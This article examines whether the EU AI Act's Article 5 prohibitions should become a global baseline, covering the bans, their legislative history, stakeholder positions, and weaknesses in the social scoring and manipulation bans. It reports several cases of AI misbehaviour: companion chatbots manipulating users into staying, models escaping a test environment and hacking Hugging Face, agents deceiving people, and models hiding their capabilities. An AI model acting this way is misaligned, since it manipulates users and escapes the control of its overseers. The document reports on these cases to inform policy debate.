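# Should the EU AI Act's banned practices become a global baseline for AI?

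## What the EU AI Act bans and how the bans could spread

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 bans certain AI practices in the Union, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and some forms of biometric surveillance (surveillance that uses bodily data such as a face or a voice). People disagree about whether the rest of the world should adopt the same bans. European officials present the Act as a model for other countries, while US officials and much of the industry call it overreach. Digital rights groups think the bans are too weak, and AI safety researchers tend to want a different set of bans altogether.

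In this debate, a "red line" is a use or behaviour of AI that the rules forbid regardless of any safeguards. A global baseline would be a minimum set of such prohibitions that states everywhere accept, in binding or non-binding form. Most red lines so far come from soft law or company self-regulation. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Act is the first law anywhere to draw them. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha similarly writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations.

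The Act sorts AI by risk, and Article 5 bans the practices whose risk lawmakers judged unacceptable. High-risk systems, the next tier down, are legal but must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. The tier below that includes systems such as chatbots, which are subject to transparency rules. The Act places few requirements on everything else.

### The ten prohibitions

Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The other two, on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added these two bans but otherwise delayed and simplified parts of the Act.

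The table follows the amended Article 5 as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A ban applies only if all the conditions in the middle column are met. A "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or has one developed, and releases it under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system for more than private purposes.

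| Practice, with its letter in Article 5(1) | Conditions | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision; people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | None in the article |
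| (b) Exploiting vulnerability | The system exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation; its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially; significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | None in the article |
| (c) Social scoring | The system rates people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal traits; the score leads to bad treatment; that treatment either comes in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour | None in the article |
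| (d) Predicting individual crime | The system assesses the risk that a person will commit an offence; it relies solely on profiling or on personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| (e) Scraping faces | The system builds or expands a facial recognition database; it does so by untargeted scraping; the images come from the internet or CCTV | None in the article |
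| (f) Inferring emotions | The system infers a person's emotions; it does so in a workplace or an educational institution | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | The system sorts individuals by their biometric data; the purpose is to work out their race, their politics, whether they belong to a trade union, their religion or philosophy, or their sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
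| (h) Live facial recognition and similar methods | The system identifies people at a distance in real time; the place is open to the public; the purpose is law enforcement | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; imminent threats to life and terrorist threats; locating suspects in listed serious crimes |
| (ba) Non-consensual intimate imagery | The system generates or alters realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexually explicit activity; the person has not explicitly consented; the provider or deployer is at fault in one of the ways described below | Edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown |
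| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | The system generates or alters such material, as EU criminal law defines it; the provider or deployer is at fault in the same ways | A defence under national law, for example for police investigations or for testing a system's safeguards |

The manipulation ban has the most conditions. If a sales chatbot lies to a customer, who then buys a phone case they did not want, the technique is deceptive and the customer would have decided otherwise. But the harm is hardly significant, so Article 5 probably does not apply, though consumer law may. The Act also defines social scoring more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A bank may still rate borrowers on how they repay. A welfare office that cut someone's benefits because of a score built from their holiday photos would very likely break the law, since the data came from a part of life unrelated to benefits.

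Article 5 bans particular practices, so the same technology may be legal in another setting. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that most systems that fall under an exception to a ban will count as high-risk instead. Lawmakers meant the duties on high-risk systems to apply in place of the ban, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for the relevant systems to 2 December 2027. For about another year, these systems face neither the ban nor most of those duties, though data protection law still applies to them.

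The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) helps companies with borderline cases by explaining how the EU's executive interprets the original eight bans. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final say over what the bans mean. Although the article leaves this implicit, the Commission considers that the bans also cover general-purpose systems and that a provider should not release one that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way.

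#### Police use of live facial recognition

The Act's term for live facial recognition and similar techniques is real-time remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance as they pass. Identification after a short delay also counts as real time, so that police cannot avoid the rule by waiting briefly before they run the match. This ban is the only one of the ten that covers just the use of a system, while the others also cover putting a system on the market or into service.

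Even for the three permitted purposes, police may use the system only if their country has passed a law allowing it. Countries may decline to pass one or may set stricter rules. The force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone. Under the exception for suspects, the offence must be on a list annexed to the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu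 also requires national regulators to report each year to the Commission, which then publishes aggregate figures.

The best-known ban works more like a licensing scheme than an outright ban. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic study of Article 5, therefore divides the prohibitions into absolute and relative ones.

#### The two bans added in 2026

Under the new bans, a provider breaks the law if it intends its system to produce the forbidden material. It is also liable if users can foreseeably and repeatably get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. European Union lawmakers list examples of safeguards in the regulation's preamble, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering outputs. They measure adequacy against the state of the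 art. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system to make such material on purpose, so accidental results do not count.

This fits awkwardly with the idea of a red line, because a general image generator that could produce fake nudes is legal only if its safeguards are good enough. That may well be the only workable rule for general-purpose tools, since banning every model that could produce fake nudes would ban a great many ordinary image generators. But any other country that copies the rule will need a regulator that can judge safeguards.

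Another limit is that the Act does not treat someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may be committing a crime under national law, but Article 5 applies to the company behind the app and probably not to the teenager.

### Reach, fines and enforcement

Article 5 applies to any provider that offers an AI system in the Union, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers that offer nothing there, if people in the Union use their system's output. Free and open-source systems are not exempt from the bans. However, a European firm can generally sell a prohibited system to customers outside the Union, because "placing on the market" refers only to the Union market. Critics have attacked this export gap.

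The Act's largest exclusion is for AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies to private contractors as well as to armies and intelligence services. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a company that sells remote biometric identification to both police and security services has to comply with the Act, according to an example in the Commission guidelines. The Act also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions.

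A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lawyer Luiza Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the cap for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, which matters a lot for bans aimed at police forces.

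Three sets of regulators share enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover the rest. Some countries are dividing enforcement further. Ireland's draft law of February 2026 would give oversight of emotion recognition at work to its Workplace Relations Commission, financial services to its central bank, and other parts to its media and data protection regulators.

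Enforcement started slowly. National authorities could enforce the original bans from 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name those authorities. But in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Early that year, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action on any of the bans. The AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

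### How the list came about

The European Commission's original proposal, of 21 April 2021, would have banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then sought different changes to it.

The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. It wanted to give the police leeway. It kept exceptions for live facial recognition, left predictive policing and most emotion recognition legal, and added national security to the exclusion for military systems. But it also extended the social scoring ban to private companies.

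The European Parliament went much further. Its draft list as of 27 April 2023, reproduced in the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), already had the broader manipulation ban, which covered "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. The full Parliament endorsed its position on 14 June 2023. Its additions included bans on scraping faces and on sorting people by sensitive traits, and it wanted no police exceptions for live facial recognition. Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. European Sources Online, a documentation service, dates Parliament's formal approval to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May.

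| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public spaces | Ban on police use, with exceptions for victims, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes | Ban on use by anyone, with no exceptions | Ban on police use, with similar exceptions and more safeguards |
| Predictive policing of individuals | Legal as a high-risk use | Ban on predictions from profiling or personality traits, including location and past crimes | Ban only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
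| Emotion recognition | Legal; high-risk for police and border authorities, otherwise mainly a duty to inform people | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |

Parliament had the most success with bans aimed at employers, schools and private companies, and the least with bans aimed at police. Most of the narrowing of the predictive policing ban came from one word, "solely". The ban on emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, still covers employers and schools but no longer covers police and border guards. On live facial recognition, Parliament gave up its full ban but got tighter exceptions. To qualify, an offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three, and the list of qualifying offences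 shrank from 32 to 16. The rights assessment and registration also became compulsory. Proposing Article 5 as a global baseline therefore means proposing a political bargain between European institutions, including its exceptions for police.

The list of banned practices has already changed once. The Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus did not change Article 5, but political groups in Parliament and several national governments asked for more bans. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, recounts that they did so while regulators in the EU and Britain were investigating sexualised AI images such as those from Grok, the AI tool on X. Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

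### Four ways the bans could travel

Foreign firms that do business in the EU already have to obey Article 5 there, which protects people in Europe but doesn't change the law anywhere else. Some of these firms may find it cheaper to make one product for all markets and choose to apply the EU's rules worldwide, which scholars call the *de facto* Brussels effect. Legislatures in other countries may also write similar bans into their own law, which is called the *de jure* Brussels effect. Governments may also agree on prohibitions together, either in United Nations texts or in a treaty such as the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which states outside Europe can join.

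## Who wants the bans exported, who opposes it, and who wants different lines

European officials have promoted the AI Act abroad for years, but nearly always as a whole. American officials tend to attack parts of it other than the bans, or international AI rules in general. Digital rights groups argue about the bans in detail and want more of them. AI safety researchers have drawn up their own lists, mostly about dangers that Article 5 doesn't mention.

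### European officials and the case for export

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called the Act "already a blueprint for the whole world" in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (2023), three months before negotiators agreed on the text. She also called for "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI", built from work such as voluntary company pledges, but she did not mention the bans. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* compares the law with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and suggests that the Act could set a global standard in the same way.

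Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragos Tudorache, made similar claims. In a Parliament press release of May 2023, Benifei said the law should "steer the political debate on AI at the global level". Their committees had just voted for a much longer list of bans, but both men talked about the law as a whole. After the December 2023 deal, Tudorache praised the law's safeguards "against any abuses of technology by public authorities", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. He presumably meant the limits on police, although Parliament had just given up much of what it wanted on those limits.

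Supporters of exporting the bans argue that AI products cross borders easily, so companies can move to wherever the rules are laxest. To prevent that, the European Union's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written for United Nations talks, asks for compatible rules "building on existing binding frameworks". EU officials add that people will not use AI they do not trust, and that their law intervenes only where the risk is too high.

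This argument works well for some of the bans. Clearview AI scraped billions of photos from the web, including photos of Europeans, and has fought fines from European data protection authorities. A ban in the US, where the company is based, would probably have been more effective. The argument works less well for emotion recognition in schools, since a lax rule in one country does little harm to pupils in another. The case for exporting that ban has to rest on the claim that children everywhere have the same rights.

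At the UN talks in Geneva in July 2026, the EU said it was "ready to share its experience" and to learn from others (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), but it did not ask anyone to copy its bans.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, thinks the US is heading the same way anyway. She said at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina in September 2026 that the differences in practice "are not so big". She sees Europe as regulating in advance, while American rules come from court cases and hundreds of state laws. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) compares her claim with recent news. Meta had just settled with 51 attorneys general and agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook, while the Commission had sent more than 30 AI providers questions, mostly about safety and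 copyright. These examples give some support to her view of technology rules in general, but none concerns a practice that Article 5 bans.

EU diplomacy has recently moved towards the most advanced models. In her September 2026 address, von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring the leading US labs together to discuss risks (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*). Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, citing AI agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Any agreement the EU reaches is more likely to cover agents like these than social scoring.

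### American objections

Under President Biden, the US preferred voluntary commitments and rules for particular sectors. Seven large AI companies made safety pledges at the White House in July 2023, and that October Biden signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write guidance for their own fields. Bloomberg reported the same month that the State Department had warned the EU about its draft law. American officials thought that the law would favour the biggest companies, which could best afford to comply, and that some of Parliament's rules on AI models relied on vague terms.

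In October 2024 the Biden administration banned US national security agencies from using AI to infer people's emotions from data about them, with narrow exceptions, or to infer their religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains similar bans, but the Act exempts national security altogether, so the American rule went further on this point.

President Trump's administration opposes new AI rules much more broadly. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". His examples of bad European law were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The US also denied a visa to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, in December 2025. Euronews (2026) links the denial to European efforts against hate speech and disinformation.

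In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, launched the Carolina Principles, which urge G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy ...". His argument has merit, since laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety already cover a lot of what people do with AI, and a fixed list of bans may become outdated. It is stronger against Article 5's ban on manipulation, which overlaps with consumer law, than against the limits on live facial recognition, since few older laws anticipated that police could identify everyone in a crowd.

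A Reuters report carried by the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS (2026) notes that US aims at the G20 also largely match what the biggest AI companies want. The ministers ended the meeting with a statement warning against overly strict rules for emerging technology, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The EU is a G20 member, so the wording was presumably mild enough for it to accept.

Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump told the assembly later that month that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He did not discuss particular bans, and he does not oppose all of them. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI fakes. But because he rejects international control on principle, he will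 probably not join a treaty on prohibited uses, even a sensible one.

### Industry and the question of legitimacy

The European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, complained that negotiators had put speed before quality in the December 2023 deal on the Act. Most of its criticism concerned duties on powerful models and high-risk systems, but it also objected that the Act would ban some low-risk systems. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models, but not on the bans.

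*Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a post on the European economic policy blog Silicon Continent, describes a more specific complaint about Article 5. An American entrepreneur who had built a tutoring program that adapts to each child told the blog he would stay out of Europe. His main problem was the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but Article 5 also bans one of the program's main features, inferring pupils' emotions so that it can respond to their frustration. The complaint has some merit, since a tutor that notices frustration could help a struggling child. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so the program could still slow down after a pupil gets three fraction problems wrong in a row.

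Some critics object to how EU rules spread, regardless of what the rules contain. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that people who celebrate the Brussels effect mistake compliance for consent. Meta changes its products because breaking EU rules is expensive. It earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has already paid heavily for violating EU privacy law. Its users outside the EU never voted for those rules. Mei and Broyde also argue that the EU treats its legal values as universal, even for countries with different political traditions.

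Mei and Broyde have a point about the *de facto* Brussels effect. Their objection is much weaker when a country's own parliament passes a similar ban or its government joins a treaty, because the people affected then have a say through their representatives. The objection also does not show that any particular ban is wrong. Mei and Broyde want people to have a right to refuse AI systems that intrude on conscience, and a ban on software that guesses people's religion from their faces seems to fit that quite well.

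### European doubts and the Digital Omnibus

Some of the Act's best-known critics are European. President Emmanuel Macron warned in December 2023 that Europe might regulate things it no longer produced or invented. He was mainly worried about the new rules for general-purpose models, a field in which France had a promising company, Mistral. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that criticised the GDPR and the AI Act for their complexity and overlaps.

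A year later Draghi called on the EU to suspend the high-risk phase "until we better understand its drawbacks". In the same speech he said the first rules, including the bans, had taken effect without major complications. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, went further in an interview that month. He wanted to "stop it and undo what already applies", or at least change it substantially, and the bans were among the few parts that already applied. But he also said it would have been better to close specific legal gaps, and one could describe the bans in Article 5 as an attempt to do that.

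The Digital Omnibus followed Draghi's position. It postponed the main high-risk duties, kept the eight original bans and added two more.

The most practical reason is that the high-risk duties depend on technical standards, which tell companies how to show that a system complies. These standards were not ready. Virkkunen said in November 2025, in remarks carried by Youboox, that companies needed them a year before the duties took effect. The bans don't need such standards, because a company complies by avoiding the banned practice. They had also applied since February 2025, so suspending them would have made social scoring legal again, which few politicians would defend. The think tank CEPA had predicted in mid-2025 that the bans would stay while other deadlines slipped.

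The bans were also easy to keep because few large European companies sell systems that Article 5 clearly prohibits, and regulators had announced no enforcement action that might have upset anyone. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that they work well, but it does show that no strong lobby opposed them, even when the EU was looking for rules to cut.

Lawmakers added the new bans after the outrage in early 2026 over Grok's fake nudes, when a ban on such tools was popular and easy to explain. "AI must never be used to humiliate, exploit or endanger people," the Irish MEP Michael McNamara said of the deal, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). McNamara, one of the few EU politicians to have praised a specific ban, called it a red line drawn by the EU and did not mention other countries.

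The delay has hurt the Act's reputation abroad. Uuk notes that the *New York Times* has described the law, once hailed as a blueprint, as a cautionary tale. Much of that story concerns the high-risk rules, though, and a foreign government could copy the bans without them. But the high-risk rules are meant to cover the uses that Article 5's exceptions allow. A country that copied only the bans would therefore have fewer safeguards on police facial recognition, for example, than the EU intends.

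### Rights groups and the export gap

Digital rights groups were fairly pleased with Parliament's 2023 position, which banned live facial recognition in public without exceptions, but they saw gaps in it. *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, criticised Parliament for failing to ban AI that helps border guards push migrants back illegally or profiles people in a discriminatory way. In a statement carried by the news site Scoop (2022), Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now had called for "comprehensive red lines". He had in mind "utterly indefensible" systems that claim to detect lies from tiny facial movements or to read people's politics from their features.

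The final Act disappointed human rights groups. In December 2023, Amnesty International called the decision not to fully ban live facial recognition a "devastating global precedent". The groups mainly argue that the state can do the most damage with surveillance, because it can arrest and deport people, yet the exceptions mostly benefit police, border guards and security services. For example, a border guard may use a camera to guess whether an asylum seeker is lying, although an employer may not do the same to a worker. The groups worry even more about the exclusion for national security, because governments can interpret that term broadly.

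The governments reply that live facial recognition might find an abducted child, that police need approval before they use it, and that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The treaty argument is specific to the EU, so it gives other countries no grounds for excluding national security. The exceptions also depend on independent courts and regulators, which many countries lack. If a government without them copied Article 5 word for word, it would get a legal basis for police facial recognition with few of the checks. This is why the rights groups' criticism matters so much for a global baseline.

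They also object to the export gap, which leaves European companies free to sell banned systems abroad. Parliament tried to close it in June 2023 by proposing to extend the Act to EU-based providers that sell systems listed in Article 5 outside the Union, but the proposal was dropped in negotiations with the Council.

The Act also applies to deployers based in the Union, so a European firm may well break the law if it runs a social scoring system for a foreign client instead of selling the software. Separate EU export controls require a licence for some surveillance technology, but authorities can approve sales case by case.

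Amnesty found in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology, including facial recognition, to buyers in China's surveillance apparatus. It later called the gap in the Act a "dangerous double standard". If the EU banned such sales, the buyers might turn to Chinese or American suppliers, but the same is true of many export controls. The EU will struggle to convince other countries that a practice is unacceptable while its own companies may profit from it there.

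### Safety researchers' red lines

AI safety researchers worry more about what advanced systems can do than about who uses them. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published a statement in Beijing with five red lines. Its signatories included the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

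The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* (Armangau, 2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed it, including ten Nobel laureates and staff of leading AI companies. The call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It offers examples but does not insist on a particular list.

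| Danger | Article 5 | Beijing statement, 2024 | Global Call's examples, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and social scoring | Bans social scoring and untargeted face scraping; restricts live facial recognition by police | Not covered | Ban on AI for mass surveillance and social scoring |
| Deception | Bans manipulation that causes significant harm | No system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines | No system that passes as human without saying so |
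| Weapons of mass destruction | Not covered | No system that substantially helps people design them | The same, and no AI control over nuclear launches |
| Cyberattacks | Not covered | No system that can carry out seriously harmful attacks by itself | No uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Loss of control | Not covered | No copying or improving itself without human approval and help; no undue pursuit of power | No self-replication without human permission; no system that people cannot shut down at once |

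Red lines on uses and red lines on capabilities need different enforcement. An inspector can visit a school and see whether it has installed emotion recognition cameras. Experts have to test a model to learn whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do. Capability lines also have to apply before release, because a ban on use comes too late once a dangerous model has escaped or anyone can download it.

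The AI Act addresses such dangers through duties rather than bans. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A July 2026 incident suggests otherwise. OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk notes that it was unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before release. None of the ten bans covers the incident, while the Beijing line on cyberattacks applies to what a system can do, whether or not it has been released.

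The two lists are compatible in principle. A country could ban both social scoring and models that copy themselves without permission. Benifei, who negotiated Article 5, signed the Global Call. Its supporters welcome the EU's law but think a patchwork of national and European rules cannot control a technology that crosses borders.

In practice, the two lists compete for staff and diplomatic effort. The Commission's AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit. States may also find one list much easier to accept than the other. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the Beijing statement, and its omission of surveillance may well have helped. Few governments want AI to help terrorists build weapons, but many want to keep facial recognition for their police. If negotiators put both lists into one treaty, they could lose the states that would have signed the part on weapons and loss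 of control.

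## Are the bans clear and sound enough to copy?

The Act does not define several key terms in Article 5, including "subliminal techniques" and "significant harm". Companies and regulators therefore rely on the non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. A foreign parliament that copied only Article 5 would miss much of how Europeans interpret it.

The guidelines also leave some doubt about how to interpret the bans. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission wants a generally broad reading, so that companies can't get round the bans. But under a paragraph on fines in the February 2025 text, the scope of the bans "should be interpreted narrowly". Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that every case needs its own assessment. The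 guidelines became available in all EU languages only on 29 July 2025, four days before national authorities could start enforcing the bans.

### Social scoring

Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who translates Chinese law, has argued for years that China has no single national score for citizens, although many people believe the government gives everyone one and punishes those who score badly. Vincent Brussee, who studied China's social credit system at the Berlin think tank MERICS, likewise found a patchwork of mostly low-tech schemes that deal more with companies than with individuals.

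China's "social credit" system consists mainly of blacklists, company records and local pilots. Chinese courts blacklist people who fail to obey judgments against them, typically by not paying a debt, and those people cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Companies with the top rating for tax compliance get priority at customs. Most citizens and companies are on no list at all. The local pilots come closest to the popular picture of social credit. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, started its residents at 1,000 points, added points for good deeds such as volunteering and deducted them for offences such as traffic violations. The central government has since told cities not to use personal scores to deny people basic public services.

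Article 5 would probably not cover most of China's social credit system. A debtor blacklist records a court's decision, so no AI system evaluates the debtor over time, however harsh the resulting travel ban. The European Commission considers company scores exempt unless they combine ratings of individual people and directly affect those people. A points table like Rongcheng's may not count as AI under the Act, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by humans.

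If a city automated such a scheme with machine learning, though, the result would closely resemble one of the Commission's examples of a banned practice. In that example, a municipality withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents, partly because they returned library books late or volunteered too little. Banning such a system before anyone builds it is reasonable. But a government that copies the ban to keep out "the Chinese system" misunderstands both that system and the ban.

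The ban may matter more for European welfare offices. In one of the European Commission's examples, which closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority uses criteria such as low income and dual nationality to sort parents into categories such as "gross negligence", then stops their benefits and demands repayment. The Commission would also prohibit a fraud score that relies on a spouse's nationality or on whether someone has an internet connection. Extra inspections alone count as unfavourable treatment. The ban applies even when a person is involved in the decision, as long as the score plays an important enough role in it.

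The ban on social scoring does not cover most credit scoring. Genicot writes in *Scoring EU Citizen in the AI Era* that extending the ban to private companies was the only major amendment to the Commission's proposal on scoring. Even so, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that ordinary credit checks, insurance risk scores and fraud detection remain legal if they use relevant data and proportionate safeguards. A car insurer may charge more if a device in the car records speeding, but a life insurer may not set premiums using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank.

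Critics can fairly object that the ban's scope depends on which data count as "related". Other EU laws often specify this. The Consumer Credit Directive, for example, forbids lenders from taking information from social networks. In a country without such laws, the regulator would have to decide which data a bank may look at.

The system used by France's family benefits agency, CNAF, is hard to judge even with those laws. It scores recipients on how likely they are to have been overpaid, and a low income or unemployment can raise the score. Amnesty International, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and other organisations challenged the system before France's highest administrative court in October 2024. The Commission allows welfare agencies to use lawfully collected data that are relevant to a benefit, such as income. But the poorest families face the most inspections as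 a result. A court could still find this treatment unjustified, but the Commission's examples do not establish whether it is.

The examples on refugee camps are even harder to reconcile, because in both of them authorities can use people's daily behaviour in a camp against them. The Commission thinks the ban may apply when an authority uses cameras and motion sensors to judge which migrants might abscond. But it allows authorities to use data on behaviour in the camp to decide on resettlement, if they follow migration law and treat people proportionately.

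### Manipulation

Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot every evening. When he says he is going to bed, the chatbot replies that it will be miserable without him, and he stays for another hour. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that popular companion apps answered more than a third of the farewells in the study with tactics such as guilt or hints of a secret. In their experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

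The message may well be "purposefully manipulative", though it is hardly subliminal, since the man can read it. The European Commission applies the term "purposefully manipulative" to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. The company need not have intended this, because a chatbot can learn to manipulate from its training data or from user feedback. But the Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A company that rewarded its model for long conversations would probably struggle to argue that the resulting manipulation was incidental.

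The separate ban on exploiting vulnerability is unlikely to help him. The Commission does not treat loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, since anyone can be lonely. The ban might apply if he were 15 or had a disability. Otherwise, the regulator has to use the general ban on manipulation.

Next, the regulator has to show that the message distorted his behaviour. His goodbye is good evidence that he would otherwise have left. It is harder to show that the chatbot appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision, because he knew he was talking to software and could have closed the app. The regulator would normally judge this by the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but it may consider the effect on the individual when the manipulation is highly personalised.

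The case is most likely to fail on the harm requirement. One lost hour of sleep is not significant harm. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, such as when a companion app makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It also describes a harmless companion app, which is human-like and engaging but unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment. Most real cases will fall between the two. The regulator can act before the harm happens, but it must show that the harm is reasonably likely and that the chatbot's technique would cause it. The company will argue that the cause is the man's loneliness, which began before he installed the app.

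Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the Commission's original draft could miss harm that accumulates without any single event serious enough to cross a legal threshold. The final Act improves on the draft by also covering unintended effects and harm to groups. But someone still has to prove that many small nudges add up to significant harm, and the company usually holds the data.

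Other critics found the word "subliminal" too narrow for the ways AI influences people. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023), Juan Pablo Bermúdez and colleagues proposed a broader definition that covers cases where people are unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects on their decisions and beliefs. The Commission's guidelines now contain almost the same wording. That answers much of the criticism in Europe, but a country that copied Article 5 alone would not get the definition.

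Some harm threshold makes sense, because without one a law with such heavy fines might cover a great deal of ordinary advertising. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. EU consumer law has no such threshold and can deal with less serious commercial manipulation. Some campaigners want the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to create a duty of care for AI in emotionally sensitive settings, which would probably help the man more than Article 5 does. A specific rule against chatbots that pressure people to stay would be easier to enforce, and other countries could copy it without the long list of conditions.

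### Emotion recognition

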